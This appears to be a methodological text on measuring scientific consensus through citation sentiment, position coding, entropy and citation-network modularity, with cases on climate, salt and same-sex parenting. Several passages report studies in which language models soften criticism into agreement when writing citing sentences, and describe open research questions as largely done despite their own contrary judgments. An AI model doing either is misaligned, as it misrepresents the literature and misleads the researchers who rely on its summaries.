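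| Writer | Contrasting sentences | Contrasting originals that stayed contrasting | Citations matched to a database record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | – | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% | 40% |

The models often turned contrasting sentences into supporting ones, but they turned only 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting sentences into contrasting ones. The shortfall in criticism was especially clear in discussion sections, where the human authors were more critical than in the average section and every model was less critical than its own average.

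Some of this could be an effect of guessing. Contrasting sentences are a minority, and Liu and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer, which tends to make rare answers rarer. But guessing should also have reduced supporting sentences, which made up only 21% of the originals. Five of the six models wrote more of these than the human authors did, up to 41%, so they seem to lean towards agreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote slightly fewer, so guessing may be enough to explain its result.

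Liu and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on the model that labelled the sentences. A second model found even fewer contrasting replacements, between 5% and 10%. Three people labelled 77 original sentences and GPT-5.1's replacements for them. By majority vote, supporting sentences rose from 37% to 55%, and contrasting ones fell from 26% to 18%. That fall is only about six sentences, so the human check supports the rise in agreement more firmly than the loss of criticism.

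Giving GPT-5.1 more information barely helped. In a test set where a third of the original sentences were contrasting, about 10% of the sentences it wrote were contrasting when it saw only the neighbouring sentences. The figure stayed between 10% and 11% when it also received the whole paragraph, the paper's abstract or access to web search. None of these additions necessarily showed what the authors thought of the missing work.

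The human authors cited themselves or a direct coauthor in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models cited those same people in fewer than 2%. If authors accept such suggestions, camps that mostly cite their own members could look more open in a citation network without anyone becoming more receptive to the other side.

If the share of negative citations has fallen since 2023, writing tools are therefore one possible cause, along with growing agreement. But the experiment can't show how large a fall they have caused in published papers, mainly because the models wrote sentences from scratch instead of editing an author's draft. Authors can also restore criticism that a model leaves out. The experiment covers only one field, and several of the models were small or already old when the study appeared in September 2026.

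The largest unknown is how many published citing sentences a model wrote from scratch. If models wrote all of them, the results above imply that the contrasting share would fall by between a tenth and just under a half, depending on the model. If models wrote a fifth of them, the share would fall by 2% to 9%, and a small change in a classifier's error rate could easily hide a fall of that size or produce a false one. A more direct test would be to give models complete drafts from before 2022, ask them to improve the writing, and count how many critical sentences remain critical.

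## Sorting papers by the side they take

*Position coding* records which answer each paper supports, whatever the paper cites. It can therefore detect a dispute between researchers who don't cite each other, which a search of citing sentences can't.

The researcher first writes a coding guide, a set of rules for assigning positions. For the claim that heavy coffee drinkers have a higher risk of pancreatic cancer, the guide might code a paper as *for* if it reports a higher risk or treats the link as a fact, and *against* if it finds no higher risk or disputes the link. A paper is *mixed* if some of its results support the claim and others do not, such as a higher risk in women but not in men, and *none* if it never addresses the claim. The guide also needs rules for awkward cases, such as a study that finds a higher risk that could easily be due to chance. It makes sense to try the guide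 on about 50 papers, revise it, and then make no further changes.

Two people then rate every paper separately, ideally without seeing who wrote it or when. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, Cook's volunteers saw only titles and abstracts, and used a seven-level scale that ran from an explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming to an explicit statement that humans cause less than half of it. The two ratings differed for 33% of abstracts. After the volunteers compared their reasons and changed some ratings, 16% still differed, and a third person decided those.

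Kappa, introduced earlier, can also measure how well two people agree on the side each paper takes. Suppose they code 100 coffee papers and agree on 80. If each codes 40 as "for", 30 as "against", 10 as "mixed" and 20 as "none", they would agree on 30% by chance (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2²), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.71. If they mostly disagree about whether a paper takes any position, the coding guide needs a clearer rule for implied support. If they confuse "for" with "against", the claim itself is probably unclear.

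*Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) objects that Cook's team did not test for systematic differences between raters or explain how it kept them independent. The objection is fair, because a volunteer who sees implied support too readily could shift the totals. But corrections for rating errors can also go wrong. Tol reanalysed the same data and found somewhat lower agreement. *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) traces the difference to a calculation error that created about 300 nonexistent rejecting papers. The volunteers had found only 78, so adding 300 would lower agreement from 97% to about 90%.

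The last step is to plot each position's share by year, including the share with no position. In the climate data, the share of abstracts with no position rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year, while endorsement among the rest rose by 0.1, so a plot that left out abstracts with no position would miss the larger change. Small literatures need several years of papers per plotted point. In the salt study by Trinquart and colleagues, 121 of the 269 reports date from before 2011, fewer than four a year, so one report could move a yearly share by 25 percentage points or more. Even with 30 papers per plotted point, a 50% share is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

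### Entropy as a disagreement score

*Shannon entropy*, a measure from information theory, turns the shares into one number. It measures how hard it is to guess the position of a paper picked at random:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of papers with one position. If everyone agrees, H is 0. A 50/50 split gives 1 bit, the amount of information in the result of a coin toss. A 90/10 split gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits.

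A split of 10/90 also gives 0.47, because entropy ignores which side is ahead. In the salt literature, 54% of the 269 reports supported the claim that cutting salt improves health, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive, which gives 1.39 bits. But 176 of those reports were comments, letters or narrative reviews. Of the 68 reports of primary studies (those with original data), 40% supported the claim, 50% contradicted it and 10% were inconclusive, which gives 1.37 bits. The entropy is almost the same even though the leading side is different, which is another good reason to record each paper's type and report the types separately.

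Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the positions are. A literature that is half for and half mixed scores 1 bit, the same as one that is half for and half against. If papers with no position count as a separate category, the climate abstracts score 0.99 bits, about the same as a field split evenly between two positions. Leaving those papers out lowers the score to 0.22 bits.

The chance that two randomly chosen papers take opposite sides is easier to interpret. It equals 2 × the share for × the share against. It is about 36% for the salt reports and 4% for the climate abstracts that took a position. It would be zero for the literature that is half for and half mixed. Neither number shows whether the opposing papers come from separate groups of researchers.

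### Papers that take no position

Three well-known counts of the climate literature gave different headline figures, largely because they treated papers without a stated position differently.

In 2004, the historian Naomi Oreskes reported that none of 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 rejected the consensus on human-caused warming. She counted 75% as accepting it and 25% as taking no position. Her essay gave the search term as "climate change", but *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) noted that she had used "global climate change". Anyone who repeated the search as first described would have collected a different set of papers.

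Cook's volunteers rated nearly the same papers, 894 abstracts from those years with the same search phrase. They also found no rejections, but they counted only 28% as endorsing the consensus. Oreskes had assumed that papers on the effects of warming, or on ways to limit it, accept that humans are causing it. The volunteers required some sign of this in the abstract. Authors rated 71 of their own papers from this set, based on the full text, and said that 69% endorsed the consensus. Oreskes's assumption therefore seems to have been closer to what the authors meant.

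Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, applied Cook's rating scale to a random sample of 3,000 papers added to Web of Science from 2012 to November 2020. After dropping 282 that were not about climate research, they counted 845 that endorsed human-caused warming, 1,869 that took no position and 4 that rejected it.

| Count | Abstracts | Endorsing, of all abstracts | Endorsing, of those with a position | Not rejecting, of all abstracts |
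|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Cook's team | 11,944 | 32.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 | 31.1% | 99.5% | 99.85% |

Cook's team used the fourth column for its headline figure, 97.1%, and Lynas and colleagues used the last column for theirs, 99.85%. The share of papers outside the consensus is about 20 times larger in Cook's figure (2.9%) than in Lynas's (0.15%). Most of the difference arises because the later papers contained fewer rejections, and the rest comes from the teams' different rules for calculating the share.

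The main objection to the last column is that it counts papers that take no position as agreeing. Suppose 1,000 papers mention coffee and cancer, of which 50 support a link, 50 reject it and 900 take no position. Then 95% do not reject the link, but 95% do not endorse it either, so a researcher could report a consensus for either side by choosing it as the default. In the sample that Lynas and colleagues used, 69% of abstracts do not endorse human-caused warming.

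Lynas and colleagues defend the rule with James Powell's argument that geologists rarely restate their belief in plate tectonics, so even that theory would appear to lack a consensus if only stated positions counted. Several of Cook's co-authors answered that a geologist who writes about continents colliding to form mountains implicitly endorses the theory, so a guide that counts implied support would find the consensus. Lynas and colleagues reply that judging what an abstract implies is subjective, and that researchers who doubted that humans cause climate change would be unlikely to publish many studies of its effects without raising the question.

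Counting abstracts that take no position as agreement is probably right for most climate papers. When authors rated their own papers with such abstracts, they rated 54% as endorsing the consensus. But some papers with silent abstracts reject it. Among the 2,142 papers that authors rated, volunteers had found 12 rejections from the abstracts, while the authors reported 39. The share of papers not rejecting the consensus is therefore 99.4% by the volunteers' count and 98.2% by the authors' count. These figures are uncertain because only 14% of the authors Cook's team contacted responded, but they suggest that counting silent abstracts as agreement makes dissent look rarer than it is. The safest headline figure is the share of agreement among papers that take a position, reported with the number of papers that take none.

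Even Cook's 97.1% depends on small decisions, such as counting 40 "uncertain" abstracts as not endorsing. The team reread 1,000 of the abstracts with no position and scaled up the result, so the 40 is probably an estimate based on about five abstracts. Leaving out this category raises the figure to 98.0%.

When dissent is this rare, a random sample contains too few dissenting papers to study. Lynas and colleagues therefore ranked all 88,125 papers in their collection by words common in the papers Cook's team had rated as rejecting the consensus, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and read the top 1,000. They found 28 papers that rejected the consensus. But the top 1,000 included only one of the four rejections in the random sample. If it included a quarter of all rejections, the collection contains about 112, close to the roughly 118 implied by the random sample. Both estimates depend on just four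 papers, but the keyword search clearly missed many rejections.

### Whom each side cites

Once researchers have classified each paper by the side it takes, they can check whether the papers on each side mainly cite one another. Trinquart and colleagues had two people classify each report on salt, usually from the conclusion in its abstract, and mapped 2,156 citations between the reports.

In the baseline case of Trinquart and colleagues' statistical model, the odds ratio of 1.51 mentioned earlier means that a report has a 21% chance of citing a report with the same conclusion and a 15% chance of citing one with a different conclusion. Because supporting reports were more numerous, a contradicting report would direct only about 40% of its citations to its own side, compared with 33% if it had no preference, ignoring dates and types of report. Trinquart and colleagues describe the field as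 divided into "two silos", which seems too strong for the citations but fits the coauthorship links better.

The sides also relied on different evidence. Ten systematic reviews, which are meant to collect all the relevant studies, included 48 primary studies between them. If one review included a study, the chance that another did too was only 27%. Reviews that supported salt reduction included 44% of the supporting studies on average, compared with 23% for the other reviews. Reviews that contradicted it included 42% of the contradicting studies, compared with 14% for the others. The reviewers may have chosen studies that suited them, or they may have reached their conclusions because of the studies they happened to include.

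Neal (2016), in *The salt wars described but not explained*, accepts that the two sides ignore each other but objects that nobody assessed the quality of the studies. A weak but controversial paper can attract many citations, so a polarized literature does not prove that the answer is uncertain. Neal chaired the Australian division of a group that campaigns to reduce salt, but the objection is sound. Trinquart and colleagues set out to measure the division between researchers, not to decide who was right.

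Ioannidis (2016), in *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence*, adds that published papers are what remains after researchers, reviewers and editors have made their selections. The scientists invited to comment on the study also disagreed with each other. One refused to write a commentary, called the study "rubbish", and complained that it ignored industry funding of research opposing salt reduction.

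Citations can also hide almost all the opposing evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the belief that muscle fibres in people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce the protein β amyloid, which then injures the fibres. He collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the belief and classified the 675 citations between them as supportive, neutral or critical.

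Greenberg compared ten papers with original data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six refuted or weakened it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the ten papers' 214 citations, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Three of those six reported on 35 patients in total. Twenty-eight patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer in samples that typically contain thousands. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the supporting papers, so authors were evidently avoiding the results rather than the researchers.

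Review papers amplified the belief without adding data. Greenberg counted *citation paths*, chains in which each paper cites the next, and 95% of these paths passed through four reviews from one research group. Some authors also misreported the papers they cited. One paper had found the protein in only a few fibres from two of five patients, but three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Other papers cited a hypothesis about the timing of the damage as fact.

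Unlike the salt literature, this one had no visible opposing camp. Only 21 of the 675 citations were critical, and no paper argued against the unfavorable data. Counting all the papers would have suggested a consensus, even though the ten papers with original data split four for and six against. Greenberg did the coding himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers. The case shows only that such a false consensus can happen, but that is a strong reason to count papers with original data separately.

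### Nine explanations of superconductivity

Language models can code the positions papers take in literatures far too large to read by hand. The largest attempt so far concerns superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Physicists still disagree about why some of them do this at relatively high temperatures.

Cheng and colleagues collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, a total of 17,937. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms. These included electron–phonon coupling, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and antiferromagnetic fluctuation, in which magnetism binds them. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, then scored each abstract's support for every mechanism from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"),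 guided by about 25 examples that experts had labelled.

Of these papers, 5,446 (30%) scored above zero for at least one mechanism, and those papers supported 1.8 mechanisms on average. Electron–phonon coupling was the dominant explanation in the early decades. After physicists discovered the cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors, in the late 1980s, support rose quickly for magnetic explanations and for strong interactions between electrons. Magnesium diboride increased support for electron–phonon coupling again in the early 2000s, and iron-based superconductors did the same for magnetic explanations later that decade. Support for the spin-liquid explanation has gradually declined.

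This history matches what specialists already knew, which suggests the model picks up real patterns. But the shifts follow the discovery of new materials, and different materials may have different mechanisms. A paper that credits vibrations in magnesium diboride does not contradict one that credits magnetism in cuprates. The mix of mechanisms could therefore change a great deal without any physicist changing their mind. Cheng and colleagues also analyse each family of materials separately, and those results are better evidence of disagreement.

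They also calculated a version of the scores that gives more weight to highly cited papers and newer techniques:

weighted score ∝ score × citations × average of e^(−0.05 × age of technique in years).

A technique introduced 20 years ago gets 37% of the weight of a new one. With these weights, support shifted away from electron–phonon coupling in superconductors made of a single element, and Cheng and colleagues take this as a possible sign of emerging reinterpretations. But electron–phonon coupling is the textbook explanation for these materials, so the shift more likely reflects a problem with the weights. Multiplying by citations also gives more weight to the kind of popularity that misled the myositis researchers.

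To test the method, Cheng and colleagues took 50 random papers and varied the wording of the prompt and abstracts, the randomness setting and the model. The overall pattern of scores stayed similar, with the largest differences between models. This is weak evidence for the method. If the 50 papers were typical, only about 15 supported any mechanism, so most of the scores that stayed the same were probably zeros. All the models came from OpenAI, and the test compared them with one another, not with physicists reading the same abstracts.

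Even perfect scores would be limited evidence of what physicists believe. The scale has no value for rejection, so a paper arguing that vibrations can't explain the cuprates would get the same zero for that mechanism as a paper that never mentions it. A physicist with 40 highly cited papers counts 40 times, while unpublished doubts aren't counted. Physicists also study mechanisms they consider unlikely. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, and that complete consensus is hard to reach even among themselves. Surveying physicists about one material at a time would measure their beliefs better.

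### When two findings conflict

Different materials are only one reason why papers that seem to disagree may be compatible. Two findings conflict only if they concern the same quantity under similar enough conditions and differ by more than chance would explain. A study reporting that a drug raises the level of a protein and another reporting that the drug lowers it may both be right if they used different doses, tissues or times.

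In the salt dispute, 35% of the primary studies concerned the general population and 17% concerned people with heart failure. Cutting salt could harm some heart failure patients and still help most other people. The studies also measured salt intake differently. In their 2022 *dietary sodium (salt) global call to action*, the World Hypertension League and its partners note that critics attribute some findings of harm at low intakes to inaccurate measurement and other flaws. If the critics are right, some of the conflict is about how to measure salt intake rather than what salt does.

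Chance can also create an apparent conflict. Suppose one study estimates that coffee drinkers have 1.5 times the usual risk of a disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.0, and another estimates 1.2 times, from 0.8 to 1.8. A coder who goes by statistical significance would count the first study as evidence for a higher risk and the second as evidence against it. But the difference between the estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the results are compatible. Coders can avoid this mistake by recording each study's effect size and uncertainty as well as its position.

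In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (September 2026), Zeevi, Jensen and Strome tested whether language models can work out which findings belong together. They invented records from 12 laboratories that had repeated some of one another's experiments. Some laboratories might have accidentally swapped every increase and decrease in their records. If two laboratories report opposite results for the same experiment, exactly one of them must have made this mistake. If they report the same result, either both did or neither did.

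Zeevi and colleagues gave two models 48 puzzles, first as bare logic and then as scientific prose. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which laboratories' records were swapped, given 24 constraints that could not all hold at once. The best answer satisfied 23 constraints, the second-best satisfied 22, and every other answer satisfied fewer. In one prose version, the second-best answer fitted expected biology much better than the best answer did, and in another the two fitted it about equally well. Two further versions used the first kind of prose with an instruction to set the problem out formally, and one of these added a sentence explaining that two laboratories had performed each experiment.

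| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer | Claude Opus 5 found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare logic | 90% | 96% |
| Prose, biology favors the second-best answer | 65% | 27% |
| Prose, biology neutral | 77% | 79% |
| Biology-favored prose, request to formalize | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus the sentence on paired experiments | 85% | 92% |

Claude Opus 5 could do the logic, but when biology favored the second-best answer, it chose that answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, and neither the change in biology nor the added sentence made a statistically significant difference to its results.

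Claude's choice, the second-best answer, may have been reasonable. It broke only one more constraint than the best answer and made 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports agree with the expected biology. A sensible scientist might also prefer it, and Zeevi and colleagues do not treat satisfying more constraints as more scientifically correct. The records were also artificial, and GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to write them. Adding one sentence about which findings were comparable raised Claude's success rate from 44% to 92%. A model used to find contradictions should therefore first list the population, dose, timing and measurement in each paper, then compare only findings that match on these. Otherwise it may explain away the surprising results that a study of disagreement is meant to find.

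### Why models overstate what is established

Models can also mistake a related paper for one that answers the question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers that reviewers for a language-modeling conference had recently accepted as new. Zyskind asked six leading models, all trained before the papers appeared, whether each question had already been studied, and excluded the paper that answered it from their searches. He then asked separately for a yes or no.

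In the separate judgment, GPT-6-Astra correctly called 98% of the questions unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so clearly. Across the six systems, the gap between these two figures ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points. Usually, the unclear answers called the question open but described most of the work as already done in related papers. When a question had been studied and the models had the paper that answered it, they said so clearly in 88% to 100% of cases.

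Some of this hedging could be reasonable, because related work can come close to a question without answering it, and the study counted any unclear answer as a failure to say that the question was open. Two other models labelled the answers, with a kappa of 0.80. The answers' claims about individual papers are firmer evidence. In 43 cases, the models said that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main part, and a separate check found 34 of these claims wrong. When the models checked the same papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34.

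So the models could usually identify what a paper covered but did not use that information when summarizing. Closely related papers seem to be one cause. In another set of open questions, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that had only the topic in common, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. The effect was smaller when a model could recall the missing paper from its training. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones made better judgments but had larger gaps between their judgments and their ordinary answers.

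Most of the questions are about whether anyone has studied a subject in machine learning, not whether researchers agree about it. But the same error could easily distort a count of the papers on each side. For example, a model asked to summarize the evidence on coffee and pancreatic cancer might count a study of bladder cancer as support.

To fix this, Zyskind had the model judge the question and check each cited paper separately, then fit the results into a fixed template. This raised GPT-6-Astra's clear answers from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same papers, the template raised clear answers from 52% to 92%, while telling the models to state their judgment first raised them only to 63%. The equivalent for position coding is to give the model one paper and one precisely worded claim at a time, ask for the passage that supports its label, and calculate the share of papers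 with each label instead of asking the model what the literature shows.

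## Reading consensus from the structure of a citation network

Position coding requires someone to interpret every paper. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to judge the state of a dispute from citation links alone, without reading the papers or asking experts. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, one reason for this approach is that opponents of a scientific claim often call it "premature" or suspect the experts behind it of having a political agenda, which is harder to do when the measure of consensus doesn't rely on expert interpretation.

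As adams and Light describe the method, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Search a database for papers about the claim. To study whether sunlight causes cancer, Shwed and Bearman combined terms such as "solar" and "tanning" with terms such as "melanoma" and "sarcoma".
2. Take the papers from one time window and draw the citations among them as a network. Then move the window forward and repeat.
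3. Use software to divide each network into communities.
4. Calculate *modularity*, a score for how far the links fall inside communities beyond what chance would give, and adjust it for the number of papers.
5. Plot the scores by year. A high score suggests rival groups, a falling score suggests growing agreement, and a score that falls and stays low suggests consensus.

In their study, adams and Light set the width of the window to the median age of the cited works, so that each network covered roughly the literature still in use. They compared the literature's scores with its earlier ones rather than using a fixed cutoff for a low score.

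### Modularity by hand

Six papers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose citations link papers 1, 2 and 3 to one another and papers 4, 5 and 6 to one another, and one more citation links paper 3 to paper 4. This network looks like two triangles joined by a line. The direction of the citations doesn't matter here.

Modularity is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that would do so by chance:

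Q = sum over communities of [ l / L − (d / 2L)² ],

where L is the number of links in the network, l is the number inside the community, and d is the number of link ends attached to the community's papers. The squared term comes from a *null model*, a randomized network in which every paper keeps its number of links but has random partners. Each end of a random link then has a chance of d / 2L of landing in the community.

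With one link joining the two triangles, L is 7. Each triangle has 3 links inside it and 7 link ends (2 + 2 + 3), so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, and the two together give 0.357. With four joining links, L is 10 and each triangle has 10 link ends, so the same division gives 2 × (3/10 − 0.25), or only 0.10.

| Network | Links inside groups | Share expected by chance | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
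| Two triangles, no joining links | 6 of 6 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Two triangles, one joining link | 6 of 7 | 50% | 0.357 |
| Two triangles, four joining links | 6 of 10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Ten triangles, no joining links | 30 of 30 | 10% | 0.90 |

*Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* points out that modularity partly reflects the number of communities in a network. With k equal groups that never cite each other, modularity is 1 − 1/k. A field split into two such groups therefore scores 0.5, while a field with ten unrelated specialties can score 0.9. If those ten specialties merged into two hostile camps, modularity would fall, which would look like growing agreement.

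In a real network, software has to find the communities. adams and Light used *edge betweenness*, which counts how many of the shortest routes between pairs of papers pass through each link. In the two triangles with one joining link, that link carries all nine routes between the groups, and no other link carries more than four. The software repeatedly removes the busiest link and recounts, so the network gradually breaks into groups. The researcher then usually keeps the division with the highest modularity. adams and Light got similar results from the Louvain method, which moves papers between groups as long as this raises modularity.

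### Spirals, cycles and flat lines

According to the grant summary, the project first examined six claims that scientists now accept, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. It then examined two claims it classed as contested: that mobile phones cause cancer, and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is linked to autism.

Shwed and Bearman describe three trajectories. In a *spiral*, researchers quickly settle the first question and move on to new ones that build on the answer. Modularity drops and stays low because the new papers link back to a common core. Their example is climate change research. In a *cyclical* trajectory, researchers keep returning to similar questions without settling them, as they did with smoking in the 1950s. A *flat* trajectory has no such movement. Their example is research on autism and vaccines, in which scientists were responding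 to outside criticism that Shwed and Bearman consider irrelevant.

A flat curve can't show that the critics were outsiders, let alone that their criticism was irrelevant. Judging either takes someone who knows the dispute. Adams and Light's study had a similar ambiguity. They thought that the citation network looked like a spiral but that the way people talked about the subject fitted a cycle better.

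The curves also need an outside check, and Shwed and Bearman compared them with official statements. According to adams and Light, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and cancer came before modularity had settled at a low level. IARC's 1997 report on ultraviolet radiation and the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, each came just after the sharpest fall in modularity in its literature. The IPCC's 2007 report came long after the apparent consensus. Because the timing varies this much, the comparison is weak evidence that the curves date consensus correctly. It is better evidence that modularity ends up low for claims that scientists accept, although Shwed and Bearman already knew how those six cases had turned out.

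### Adjusting for the size of the literature

Larger networks can hold more communities and so reach higher scores. To make windows comparable, adams and Light followed Shwed and Bearman and scaled each score "by the logged number of papers". They evidently divided by the logarithm. Their chart for the whole literature stops at 0.20, so if they had multiplied, the original scores would have been around 0.03 at most, far too low for what they call strong segmentation.

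This adjustment can create a fall by itself. Suppose modularity is 0.6 in a literature of 100 papers and still 0.6 when the literature has grown to 10,000. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6 and that of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the adjusted score drops from 0.13 to 0.065. It halves although the unadjusted score has not moved. (Other logarithms give different scores but the same halving.)

Dividing by the logarithm would be right if modularity normally doubled over that range when nothing else changed. But a score of 0.6 can't double, because modularity can't exceed 1, so the adjustment must overcorrect for literatures that start out strongly divided and grow a great deal.

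The size of this effect depends on how much the network grows. Scaling alone halves the score only if the number of papers is squared, as in the example. Growth from 500 papers to 8,000 would lower it by 31%. The adjustment could therefore easily explain a slow decline over several decades, but probably not a steep fall within a few years. Plotting the adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side would show the difference. The broader problem also arises outside citation networks. *Comparing Modularity Scores across Different Social Networks* (2026) discusses the pitfalls of such comparisons and describes their growing use to judge consensus or polarization.

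### The children of same-sex parents

For their study of same-sex parenting, adams and Light searched Web of Science for papers that mentioned parents together with words such as "same-sex", "gay" or "lesbian". They kept 19,430 publications (another passage gives 19,761). The citation network's modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply over the next decade, and stayed low until the data end in 2013. They interpret this pattern as a spiral.

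The search also picked up many papers on other subjects, such as studies of children who were themselves gay, comparisons of same-sex twins, and studies comparing children with the parent of their own sex. To see whether these papers had produced the result, adams and Light built three smaller networks. They started with the works cited in three briefs submitted to the Supreme Court and in a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, and followed references outwards. One step gave 523 publications, two gave 1,667 and three gave 2,912.

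All three networks showed the same general pattern, and from the late 1990s their curves nearly matched the original. But the fall came later in the narrower sets. The off-topic papers had apparently made agreement look older than it was among the papers closest to the question, which makes it hard to date the settlement.

These checks are also less independent than they look. The briefs and the statement all seem to have argued that the children fare equally well, and their writers had reason to cite research that supported this view. A network that starts from their references could easily leave out dissenters. Starting from the works cited by both sides, including the brief that opposed same-sex marriage, would have been a harder test.

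Low modularity can't show what researchers agree on. The curve might have looked the same if they had agreed that the children fare worse. To find out what they agreed on, adams and Light examined the most cited tenth of papers in the windows ending in 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2010.

In the 1985 window, the studies were mostly small, relied on interviews and had mixed results. Some found that children of same-sex parents were more likely to experience a divorce or a change in family roles. By 1990, researchers were comparing single parents with other single parents, which helped separate the effect of a parent's sexuality from that of a breakup, and were starting to find no difference. In the last two windows, the dominant conclusion was "no differences", and the few differences reported favored the children of same-sex parents. Throughout, the papers concentrated on lesbian mothers and on the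 children's own sexual orientation, so there was less evidence on gay fathers and other outcomes.

The reading supports the claim of consensus better than the curve does. It also suggests another explanation for the high modularity at the start. Adams and Light describe in 1985 a young field with mixed results, not two established camps. They left out windows ending before 1977 because there were too few papers, and remark that in such a small literature almost everyone works separately on a new problem. They call this the most basic form of "no consensus", which is true in a sense, but working separately isn't a dispute. Some of the later fall in modularity may just show that researchers had begun to read one another.

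Reading only the most cited papers risks missing a minority view that is rarely cited. The researchers who criticized the consensus in 2012 complained that few studies used representative samples. In reply, adams and Light argue that this criticism concedes that the consensus exists and questions only whether the evidence justified it. Their reading seems fair, and it makes a large hidden opposition less likely.

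### Are the communities camps or specialties?

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) argue in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* that the communities in a citation network are usually specialized subfields rather than opposing sides. Bibliometricians often divide citation networks to find such subfields. In the lecture slides *applications bibliometrics*, Šubelj (2026) gives the goal as finding groups of publications on related topics, and hopes that experts will recognize each group's topic.

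The salt dispute shows how weakly opinion can affect citation patterns. If the two sides were equally large, the chances of citation given earlier (21% within a side and 15% across) would put about 58% of citations within a side, and dividing the papers by opinion would give a modularity of about 0.08. Topics can easily divide a literature more sharply. Software that looks for the division with the highest modularity might well separate studies of heart failure patients from studies of the general population without identifying the two sides of the dispute.

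Bruggeman and colleagues also doubt that a lack of citations indicates disagreement. The salt study partly supports the assumption that it does, because authors cited the other side less. But some geologists cite both camps in the North China Craton dispute together. These citations link the camps in the network, so modularity could be low even though the question is unresolved.

Shwed and Bearman reply that the critics misunderstand the role of communities in the method. They are interested in how much the divisions matter to the structure of the whole network, which doesn't require each community to be a camp. This answer is reasonable, but it works only if disputes are the main reason the divisions grow or shrink, and there are now several cases where they were not.

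One comes from the project itself, whose grant summary reports surprisingly high division in research on smoking and cancer during the 1970s. Through interviews, the project traced this to scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette. Shwed (2015), in *Robust Science*, later combined the citation analysis with a reading of the texts and concluded that this collaboration with the tobacco industry had led researchers toward discovering the dangers of passive smoking. The scientists working on a safer cigarette presumably accepted that ordinary cigarettes were dangerous. They may have disagreed with others about whether a safe cigarette was possible, but that is not the claim under study.

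Modularity can also fall without a disagreement being resolved. Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026), in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, studied three areas that combined previously separate lines of work. They built co-citation networks of the outside papers that each area relied on. In higher-order network science, which studies interactions among three or more things, modularity fell from 0.820 for the period before 2020 to 0.549 for the period from 2020 onward.

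The main event was a 2020 review article that cited work from physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience. When Nakajima and colleagues compared overlapping three-year windows, removing that review left only about a fifth of the fall around 2020. One paper would probably have less influence on the direct citation networks that Shwed and Bearman used, because a review with 500 references adds at most 500 direct citations but 124,750 pairs of co-cited papers.

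The other two areas depended less on a single paper. In superstring theory, modularity dropped in the mid-1980s, after a theoretical breakthrough in 1984 brought together particle physicists and gravity researchers. About half of that drop remained when the most influential paper was removed. Physicists went on arguing for decades about whether the theory describes the real world. In graph representation learning, a branch of machine learning, modularity fell through 2021 and then rose until 2024. By Shwed and Bearman's rule, the rise would look like a consensus breaking down. Nakajima and colleagues think it more likely that the area was dividing into specialties.

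They chose areas that had visibly formed or changed, so their results don't show how often this explains a fall in modularity, but they do show that it can produce a large one. Researchers already interpret such falls differently. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice* found that modularity in research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited, fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. It concluded that the field had consolidated, and pointed to a new handbook and an influential textbook from about that time. This is more cautious than concluding that the field had reached consensus, and probably better, since researchers still argue about whether anyone should use the impact factor.

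### Hostile citations

An ordinary citation network counts every citation as agreement. Mark Regnerus, one of the 2012 critics of the research on same-sex parenting, received several citations from supporters of the consensus who wanted to refute him. In the network, these citations made him look like part of the literature he was attacking.

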